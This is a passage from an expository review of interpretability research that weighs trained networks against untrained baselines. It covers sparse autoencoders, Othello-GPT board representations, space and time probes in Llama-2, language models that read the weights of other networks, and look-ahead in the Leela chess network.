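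A later benchmark, *SAEBench* (Karvonen and others, 2025), compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy, and the results depended heavily on the measure. The trained model's SAEs had only slightly higher description scores, but they did much better on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to predict a labelled concept. The random model's SAEs scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing a concept's features disrupts that concept without affecting others.

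That last result doesn't mean the random model had separated its concepts better. Probes applied directly to the activations, with no SAE, were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. *SAEBench* warns that comparisons between models can mislead when probe accuracy starts at such different levels. The direct probes are also a reference point for sparse probing, because they show that the trained model's activations contained more usable information about the concepts before any SAE was applied.

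Three studies from 2026 looked for signs of training in something other than the descriptions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 also got high detection scores, but retraining them with a different random seed did not produce the same features. That is a little surprising if most of the features respond to single tokens, because a token's direction in the model doesn't change between runs. The smaller dictionaries had 16,384 entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so different runs may have grouped the tokens differently.

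*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measures how unevenly an SAE's dictionary covers the available directions, as a ratio to a theoretical minimum. For a random copy of the small language model SmolLM2-135M, the ratio was between 1.004 and 1.007, close to the minimum. For the trained model, it was higher in all ten layers tested. Both sets of dictionaries came from the same recipe and data, so the difference must come from the models. But the paper compares only one pair of models, and an uneven dictionary doesn't show what the model learned.

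*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for concepts in small groups of a model's activations, without an SAE. The researchers ran the same search on randomly initialised copies of three models.

| Model | Mean score, random | Mean score, trained | Share of the available gain | Concepts found in the random copy, out of 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0.40 | 0 |
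| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 0.51 | 11 |

The scores are again areas under a curve, where 0.5 is chance and a concept counts as found at 0.75 or above. The random copies scored above chance because similarities between the input embeddings persist through random layers. In a search without preset concepts, the random Mistral produced one apparent feature. Its tokens included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo", which have no obvious theme. The study used only one random copy of each model, so it doesn't show how much these numbers vary between seeds.

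### Randomising the SAE instead of the model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the SAE random. They were testing whether the scores depend on what the SAE has learned, rather than on what the model has learned, which was Heap and colleagues' question. Because the model was trained, good scores from a partly random SAE could still reflect concepts that the model acquired in training.

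One study compared ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with three restricted versions. The first has a frozen decoder, so its dictionary consists of random directions. The second has a frozen encoder, so each feature responds to a random mixture of activations, and training adjusts only the feature thresholds and the decoder. The third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

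The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model, and dictionaries of 73,728 entries. The paper's main result is that the restricted SAEs matched the ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Causal editing means swapping features between two inputs, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving the city's language as French.

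The headline result uses the best restricted version for each measure, but no single version matched the ordinary SAE on every measure. The table shows averages over three seeds for one type of SAE, BatchTopK.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, best single feature | Probing, best five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
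| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The right comparison depends on which part of the SAE a measure uses. A probe uses only the encoder's output. The encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so the frozen-decoder SAE's probing score of 0.69 is weak evidence that a random SAE does as well as a trained one. The SAE with a frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for probing, and it scored 0.64. Chance is 0.5, so its improvement over chance was still more than half that of the trained SAE. With tens of thousands of random mixtures to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

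Description scores also depend on the encoder, which determines when a feature is active. The 0.87 comes from SAEs with a soft-frozen decoder and a trainable encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests, because every entry in the dictionary can move a long way towards some real feature. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02, and the closest of 73,728 random directions would usually reach only about 0.09 with a given target. But if an entry starts at a random direction r, and a feature direction f is at right angles to r, the constraint allows the entry to move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a similarity of 0.8 with r and 0.6 with f. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that an entry has almost no chance of reaching 0.8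 with an arbitrary feature, but partial alignment may be enough for good scores.

A tighter limit required each dictionary entry to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting point. An entry can then reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. Explained variance dropped to 0.69, but causal editing still scored 0.68, fairly close to the trained SAE's 0.72. Large movements of the dictionary therefore contribute little, at least to editing.

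The editing scores from two other settings, a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama 3 8B, are harder to use. The trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 there, and the restricted ones between 0.48 and 0.52. The score is the average of how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, which averages to 0.5. A tie near 0.5 therefore shows mainly that neither kind of SAE could edit the model at that layer.

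Across all settings, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on editing, 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and all 30 on explained variance. "Match" is therefore too strong overall, though many of the gaps are small.

### Synthetic data with known features

The paper's strongest evidence comes from data whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each example by adding about 20 of them in random amounts. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features, then counted a true feature as recovered if some dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

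When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, these three types explained about 71% of the variance and recovered 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well even when most of its dictionary is wrong.

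TopK was the exception, recovering 99.9% of the features in the equal case and 43% in the mixed one. It allows exactly 20 active features per example, whereas BatchTopK only fixes the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

On real activations, restricted TopK SAEs also came close to fully trained ones, and the researchers conclude that TopK's advantage is an artefact of their simplified data. That conclusion seems premature, because TopK again did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. The average similarity between each true feature and its closest dictionary entry was 0.83 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Real activations have no list of known true features, so similar scores on the standard measures can't show whether TopK found them. Heap and colleagues used TopK SAEs throughout,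 so their result can't be explained just by the failure of other SAE types here.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) questions the measures on different grounds, finding that some of those in *SAEBench* got worse as SAEs were trained. Korznikov and colleagues describe their own results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a rejection of SAEs.

### Language models that read weights

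Newer tools don't use activations. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the printed weights of small networks and asked what each had learned to do. They reported no controls using untrained networks. Kundu repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5 and added such controls.

Claude recognised all ten untrained networks and explained how. For one network, it cited the overall scale of the weights and the biases (constants added to each unit's sum), which were all exactly zero. For others, it cited the limits of a standard initialisation method, which draws each weight between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. With eight inputs, no weight can exceed 0.354, whereas in one trained network a single input had weights as large as 17. Claude could therefore recognise an untrained network from the range of its numbers, without working out what the network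 computes.

Claude also gave unreliable answers about trained networks even when it correctly identified the untrained controls. In one experiment, Kundu used networks trained on four simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). To hide the task, Kundu gave every network eight inputs and four outputs, filling in unused ones, but these are LunarLander's dimensions. Claude called all three untrained networks untrained, but it answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts on trained ones, usually because of the shape alone. Only seven of those attempts were on a LunarLander network.

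Claude did better at naming Atari games, answering correctly in 14 of 20 attempts without a list of candidates, but it relied partly on recall. For Pong and Breakout, it found which bytes of the console's memory had the largest weights, then matched them to memory maps it remembered. For Ms. Pac-Man, it also found the important bytes but had no map to match them to, and it got all five attempts wrong.

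Kundu's controls did not include a trained network with shuffled weights, which would be a harder control. Shuffling preserves the unusually large weights, so Claude would have to detect that the network no longer computes a sensible policy.

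## Claims that training produced a world model

The best-known evidence that a neural network learned a model of a world comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, solely to predict the next move. It had eight layers of 512 units and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The data contained no description of the board, the colours of the discs or which squares were next to each other.

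After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model made an illegal top prediction in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorising games can't explain the low error rate, because a version that never saw a game opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

Training clearly taught the network to play legally. Li and colleagues also used the untrained copy to answer the separate question of whether training gave the network a representation of the board.

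### Reading the board

They trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Guessing "empty" for every square is wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the probes' percentage error rates for an untrained network, the network trained on random games, and one trained on a smaller collection of championship games.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, random games |
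|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

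Training the network made little difference to the error of linear probes, which fell from 27.6% to 20.4% at layer 3, about a quarter of the possible reduction. The error of nonlinear probes, which had one hidden layer, fell from 26.2% to 1.7% at layer 7, or 94% of the possible reduction.

The untrained network's score comes from information about which squares are occupied. A square is occupied if its token has appeared in the list of moves, and random layers pass that information along. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares, half of the 47% that are occupied on average. The untrained network comes close to that error rate with either kind of probe. The trained networks also come close to it with a linear probe, so the linear probes recovered very little about colour from any of the networks.

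On the untrained network, the nonlinear probe gained almost nothing over the linear probe, although it had labelled examples and could combine activations just as it could on the trained network. The untrained baseline is most useful in cases like this, where it rules out the main alternative explanation, that the probe computed the board state and the network did not.

### Mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did so nonlinearly. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. A linear probe on the same trained network classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent with 99.6% accuracy. When the labels were black and white, a linear probe never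 exceeded 75.0%, and a nonlinear one reached 98.7%.

Suppose the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and whether black is about to move. The disc is white when exactly one of these is true. This relation is called exclusive-or, and no weighted sum of the two inputs can compute it, so a linear probe for colour fails even though the network has the information needed to work out the colour. "Mine" and "theirs" are also more useful categories for a network that predicts moves for both sides, because the same rule for legal moves then applies on every turn.

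The two studies used the same network and differed only in their question. So when trained and untrained networks score almost the same, the researcher may have tested for a property in a form that the trained network doesn't use.

The untrained baseline in the second study is hard to use because its linear probe was probably not fitted well. The probe scored only 34–37% on a randomly initialised network, about half of what Li and colleagues had measured and far below the 53% that comes from always answering "empty". A properly fitted probe should reach roughly the mid-70s using only information about which squares are occupied, so the trained network's real lead is closer to 25 points than 60, which would still be nearly all of the available gain.

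### Changing the board inside the network

Both groups also edited the network's activations to test whether it uses this representation. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and repeated this in every later layer. Nanda and colleagues added their linear probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty". Both groups then took the network's top predictions, as many as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The table gives the average number of these mistakes over 1,000 test positions.

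| Edit | No intervention | Step-by-step adjustment | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

After the edit, the network predicted the moves legal on the altered board, even for positions that no legal game can reach. An untrained network can't serve as a baseline for this test because its predictions are nearly always illegal. The probes provide the evidence that training produced the representation, and the interventions provide evidence that the trained network relies on it.

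The Othello model doesn't rely on its board representation for everything. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predictions in those positions, with 0.112 mistakes on average, so the model seems to use the shortcut alongside the board representation rather than in place of it.

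*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. It reports up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples, and high similarity between the features that different models learned. It considers this considerably stronger evidence than earlier work provided. The similarity alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mahner and colleagues found that untrained image networks resemble one another about as much as trained ones do.

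### Maps and dates in language models

A researcher can write down the complete state of an Othello game, but for a model trained on ordinary text, researchers have to choose properties with known values. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, chose places and dates. They gave names such as "Caspian Sea" or "Cleopatra" to the Llama-2 family of open language models, saved the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from them. The table gives R² on names the probe had not seen.

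| Target | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Coordinates, places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Coordinates, places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Publication date, news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes performed barely better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that such models possess "basic ingredients of a world model", but noted that a static map is not a model of how the world changes.

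They also raised a good objection to their own result, that the map could be in the probe rather than the model. Suppose a model has one feature per country and no information about where countries are. A probe can learn from its labelled examples to multiply each country's feature by that country's coordinates, and will then place every town at the centre of its country.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance is 0.5. For the largest model, this share rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for real spatial features, since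 the model could also have features for groups of countries. For example, a probe trained without Belgium can still use what Belgian towns share with French and Dutch ones.

### The reply from word vectors

In a March 2026 reply, *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz replaced the language model with static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. Each name is represented by the average of its words' vectors. No network reads the name, and the order of the words makes no difference.

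In the current version of the paper, these averages predict coordinates with an R² of 0.50–0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42–0.57, on the same places and people that Gurnee and Tegmark used. Averages can't distinguish one Springfield or King Henry from another, so Barenholtz also tried vectors computed for individual Wikipedia articles. The next table covers only the places and people that have such a vector.

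| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe), averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Word vectors (Wikipedia2Vec), averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Article vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
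| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

With the article vectors as the baseline, Llama-2-7B closes about half of the remaining gap to a perfect R² of 1 on latitude, but only a tenth of it on year of death. The article vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates, but Pythia's typical error is half as large. R² can hide such a difference because it depends heavily on the largest errors.

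Text can carry geographic information without stating it. For example, the vectors for the names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while the vectors for the names of western places are closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can add up thousands of such associations.

Much of the language models' advantage comes from sorting places by country. Guessing the average position of each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude, higher than Llama-2's. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated with the true latitudes at 0.35, compared with 0.06 for averaged GloVe vectors. When Barenholtz left out whole continents instead of single countries, every representation did worse than guessing the average position.

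But Llama-2's activations encode more than which country a place is in. After Barenholtz removed everything in them that country labels could predict, a new probe could still order places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the static word vectors could predict lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. So the activations contain a fair amount of local geography that a linear map can't recover from the word vectors.

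Static vectors come from training on billions of words, so they are not an untrained baseline, and their success is no reason to doubt that language models learned geography from text. The average of Llama-2's own input embeddings over a name is closer to the baselines described earlier, because it resembles what random layers on top of trained embeddings would pass along. The trained layers add a great deal to this average. On a slightly larger set of names, it scored 0.53 and 0.60 on coordinates and 0.52 on year of death, while the full model scored 0.88, 0.88 and 0.78.

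The word vectors block the next inference, from "a probe can decode the location" to "the model has a map". Decoding would succeed whether or not the model had a map, because associations between words already carry so much of the information. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack a world model, and describes the article vectors as an existence proof. The article vectors have an unfair advantage in the comparison, since someone has already matched each name to the person or place it means, and the datasets themselves draw on Wikipedia. A better test would use places whose true location differs from what their names and neighbours suggest.

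The same baseline applies to claims about inner states. Averaged word vectors separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an area under the curve of 0.85–0.88, compared with 0.91–1.00 for 25 language models. They also identified which of twelve emotions a story conveyed in 41–51% of cases, compared with 8% for guessing, even though the writer was told never to name the emotion.

Some claims can be checked with an even simpler baseline, such as a text search. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and trained probes to name the relation, with near-perfect results. The sentence already states the relation, so a text search would do as well. The paper also reports that, after projection onto a few main directions, the activations for "above and right" point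 in nearly the same direction as the sum of those for "above" and "right". Attention with random weights often roughly averages its input tokens, which could produce much the same pattern without training.

Their interventions are harder to dismiss. Adding a direction made the model give the intended answer in 74.3% of cases, though success ranged from 100% for "above" to 5% for "behind". But an answer counted as a success if it contained the right word, so a direction that simply made the word "above" more likely would pass the test.

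### A stricter definition

Kutluozen and colleagues, whose simulation showed that a probe can succeed on a random network about 100 units wide, respond to this problem with a definition. Let f(x) be a network's activations for an input x, and let z be the true factors behind that input, such as the positions of objects in a picture, rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1. Then write

f(x) = Wz + μ + ε

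where W is a fixed matrix, μ is a constant and ε is whatever remains, uncorrelated with z. The network has a linear world model of those factors if ε varies little compared with Wz. A successful linear probe shows only that z is somewhere in the activations. The definition requires z to account for most of what the activations do.

An ordinary probe predicts the factors from the activations, and its score is the forward R². Reverse predictivity instead predicts the activations from the factors, so its R² is the share of the activations' variance that the factors explain.

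Suppose two of ten units each copy one of two factors, and the other eight carry unrelated quantities with the same variance. A probe recovers the factors perfectly, so the forward R² is 1, but the reverse R² is 2/10, or 0.2. If the two copies had ten times the variance of the others, the reverse R² would be 20/28, or 0.71.

Two factors can explain no more variance than the two strongest directions in the activations, so Kutluozen and colleagues also report the reverse R² as a fraction of this ceiling. The raw score is still needed, because in the first ten-unit example both it and the ceiling are 0.2, which makes the fraction 1.

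Their second test, spectral concentration, takes as many of the strongest directions as there are factors, rescales them to equal variance and measures how much of their variance the factors explain. The third test, transfer, measures whether a probe trained under one condition, such as one drawing style, still works under another, as it should if the network represents position itself.

In the simulation, all networks 1,024 units wide had a forward R² of 1.000. The reverse R² was about 0.2 for random networks, 0.78 for networks trained without a penalty on large weights, and 0.99 for networks trained with one. The penalty probably pushes the factors into the strong directions, because reading a factor from a weak direction takes large readout weights. How much of a network its factors occupy therefore depends on how it was trained, even when every probe is perfect.

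Spectral concentration distinguished trained from random networks less clearly in the wider networks. Random networks scored 0.31 with 64 units and 0.71 with 1,024, compared with about 1 for the trained ones.

### Where pretrained vision models fall

To apply the tests to real networks, the researchers drew scenes of four people and two animals in two styles, underwater and Western, with the same positions in both. They compared DINOv3, an image network pretrained without labels, with untrained copies that had random weights. They then repeated the comparison on three standard sets of artificial images and on photographs of celebrities.

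| Images | Forward R², random | Forward R², pretrained | Reverse R², random | Reverse R², pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes in two styles | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Celebrity photographs | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D (a robot arm) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

On the scenes and the photographs, pretraining raised the reverse score well above the random one, to about a third of the ceiling. This places pretrained models between a random feature map and a linear world model. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models were no closer to a linear world model than smaller ones. They had higher forward scores but lower reverse scores, presumably because a general-purpose network also represents many other things.

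The scenes also provide a real example of the bias that comes from penalising a probe's weights. With the same fixed penalty for both networks, the random DINOv3 had a forward R² of only 0.33, because its activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than the pretrained ones. When the researchers chose the penalty separately for each network, the random copy's score doubled to 0.66, while the pretrained score rose from 0.88 to 0.91.

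In most models, the pretrained network transferred between styles better than its random copy. With activations averaged over the image, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell on transfer from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for its random copy. For the animals, the random copy's correlation dropped to zero or below. But a random copy of CLIP, an image network trained on captions, transferred almost as well as the trained network (0.31 against 0.34), and a random ResNet-50 transferred better than the trained one.

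Untrained networks score higher than pretrained ones in the last three rows of the table because of the images used. In pictures of one object on a plain background, the object's position, size and colour cause most of the differences between pixels. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels already had a reverse R² of 0.84, so a random network that stays close to its input will also score highly. Reverse predictivity should therefore be compared against both an untrained network and the raw input. The result can also depend on how the researcher encodes the factors. On 3D Shapes, treating every factor as a position on a simple scale turned DINOv3's deficit of 0.56 into a lead of 0.08.

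Kutluozen and colleagues regard their tests as necessary conditions only. A low score rules out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but a network that represents those factors faithfully along a curve could also score low. They suggest running the tests on the board positions in Othello-GPT and on the directions for space and time, which would show how much of those networks the decoded information takes up.

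### When training adds nothing a probe can find

A network can also learn its task without making the state of its world any easier to read. In *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, Zahorodnii (2025) trained an LSTM on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. Each observation consisted of 180 distances to the nearest obstacle, compressed to eight numbers. The LSTM learned to predict the next eight numbers from the current eight and the bird's action.

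Zahorodnii trained some of these networks on prediction alone. For others, the training loss also included the error of linear probes for the bird's height, vertical speed and angle, which pushed the networks to store these variables in readable form. This is a type of deep supervision, which trains a network's inner layers directly as well as its output.

Linear probes were then trained to decode further variables that the extra loss had left out. They did no better on networks trained only to predict than on an untrained network, but they did do better on networks trained with the extra loss. The extra loss also improved predictions by about as much as doubling the network's size.

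The networks trained only on prediction had learned something, since their predictions improved. They may have stored the left-out variables in a form that linear probes miss, as with black and white in Othello, or they may have predicted well enough without them. The probes can't distinguish these possibilities. Geometry could also explain part of the improvement from the extra loss. The sensor measures distances from the bird, so once a network stores the bird's height, a weighted sum can turn a pipe's relative position into an absolute one. The comparison used only four networks per condition, so it is better evidence that such failures occur than of how common they are.

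### Testing the behaviour instead

Another approach examines a model's predictions rather than its activations. The usual behavioural test, which Othello-GPT passed, is whether the model's next move is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that passing this test can require very little.

Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column isn't full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board, just like a network that had learned nothing. But if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its next move is still legal in more than 99% of states.

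A proper test has to check sequences of more than one move. On a board six rows high, an empty first column and one that holds a single disc allow the same next move. But the empty column has room for six more discs and the other for only five, so a run of six moves in that column distinguishes them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that such a sequence exists for any two different states, provided that the description of the system has no redundant states.

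Vafa and colleagues use two measures to assess whether a model has a world model. Sequence compression tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Sequence distinction tests whether, given histories that lead to different states, the model finds the continuations that are legal in only one of those states.

The ignorant Connect-4 model shows why both the compression and distinction tests are necessary. It treats all histories alike, so it never separates two that lead to the same position, and its compression score is perfect by the paper's definition. But it finds none of the continuations that should distinguish histories leading to different positions.

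The researchers applied the measures to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models' next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time, they usually found the shortest route, and probes seemed to recover the current location from their activations. But the new measures gave poor results. A street map reconstructed from the models' predictions contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist, and the models' routes failed when the researchers added detours. Models trained on Othello and on logic puzzles also passed the older tests but fell well short of a coherent world model.

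The comparison with an untrained Othello-GPT still holds, and training did produce a board representation that the network uses. But the behavioural tests show that a representation can be readable and in use without being complete or consistent enough to cover unusual situations.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found a similar split in agents that learn an explicit forecasting model. One part of the model encodes what the agent observes, and another predicts how that encoding will change. The researchers ran the forecasts several steps ahead under a known series of actions, then compared them with the encodings of what actually happened. On a task where a cart balances a pole, the agent TD-MPC2 scored 97.4% at ten steps when it received the exact physical state, and 29.6% when it received images.

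Agents trained for reward still did well on tasks where their forecasts were poor, and positions were easy to decode from their encodings. Other parts of the agent seem to have made up for the bad forecasts. When the researchers removed those parts from TD-MPC2 and planned with its forecasts alone, reward dropped sharply on the two tasks where forecasts from images were worst.

A perfect forecasting score would not by itself show that training produced a world model, since an encoder that maps every observation to the same numbers would also get a perfect score. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider guard against this by also decoding the physical state and comparing the errors with those for shuffled targets. An untrained encoder would be a harder comparison, particularly for positions, which random image networks often preserve. Velocities, which an agent can only work out from several images, had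 larger decoding errors and would probably show the effects of training better.

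## Claims that training produced planning

A network can represent the current state of a game without working out what to do next. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The definition doesn't specify how the agent makes its predictions, so an agent with no separate forecasting model can qualify.

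An untrained baseline bears mainly on the first condition. The other two need different evidence.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the network that proposes moves, without the search. This network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, takes one position and gives a probability for every legal move. A similar network playing without search has reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs. Leela's network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine its activations square by square.

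Leela's developers trained this version to imitate the results of searches that an earlier model had run. It could have learned to do this by recognising patterns in the position or by working through future moves itself.

To find positions where recognizing patterns was unlikely to be enough to find the winning moves, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller chess network gave any of the player's winning moves a probability above 10%. From the rest, they kept only puzzles that Leela solved and in which the opponent's reply was easy to predict, which left about 22,500.

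In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move, and the knight move makes sense only because of it.

They trained a probe to find the third move's target square, where the piece lands. The probe gives each square y a score:

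score(y) = (U·h_y) · (V·h_t)

Here h_y is the list of activations at square y, h_t is the list at the first move's target square, and U and V are learned matrices. The square with the highest score is the prediction. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy of Leela.

The probe's accuracy is 92% on the trained network and 15% on the untrained copy. That gap of 77 points is (0.92 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or about 0.91, of the available gain. A random choice among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time, so the probe does get some useful information from the untrained copy. The copy's activations probably still carry the positions of the pieces, and the probe also receives the first move's target square.

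The comparison with the untrained copy rules out the possibility that the probe works out the third move by itself from the position, but it can't show that Leela considers moves in sequence. A probe could also find h4 in a network that had learned to mark good squares for each piece without representing which move comes first. The untrained copy has learned no chess, so comparing Leela with it can't distinguish this explanation from look-ahead. The smaller trained network, which fails these puzzles, would be a more informative baseline for that purpose.

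Jenner and colleagues addressed the question with an intervention called activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled Leela's best move but hardly affected the smaller network's output. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position.

Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, patching the single square with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

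One attention head in the twelfth layer often passes information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Zeroing the attention weight between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. A rook head, for example, mostly links squares that a rook could travel between. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked the flow of information out of that move's target square. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log odds of the first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect. This is the best evidence in the study that Leela takes account of a future move's consequences.

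In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the rest, the effects were generally weaker, and the single attention weight mattered less than the other 4,095 together. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which a full evaluation of plans would involve.

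### Correct moves that the network abandons

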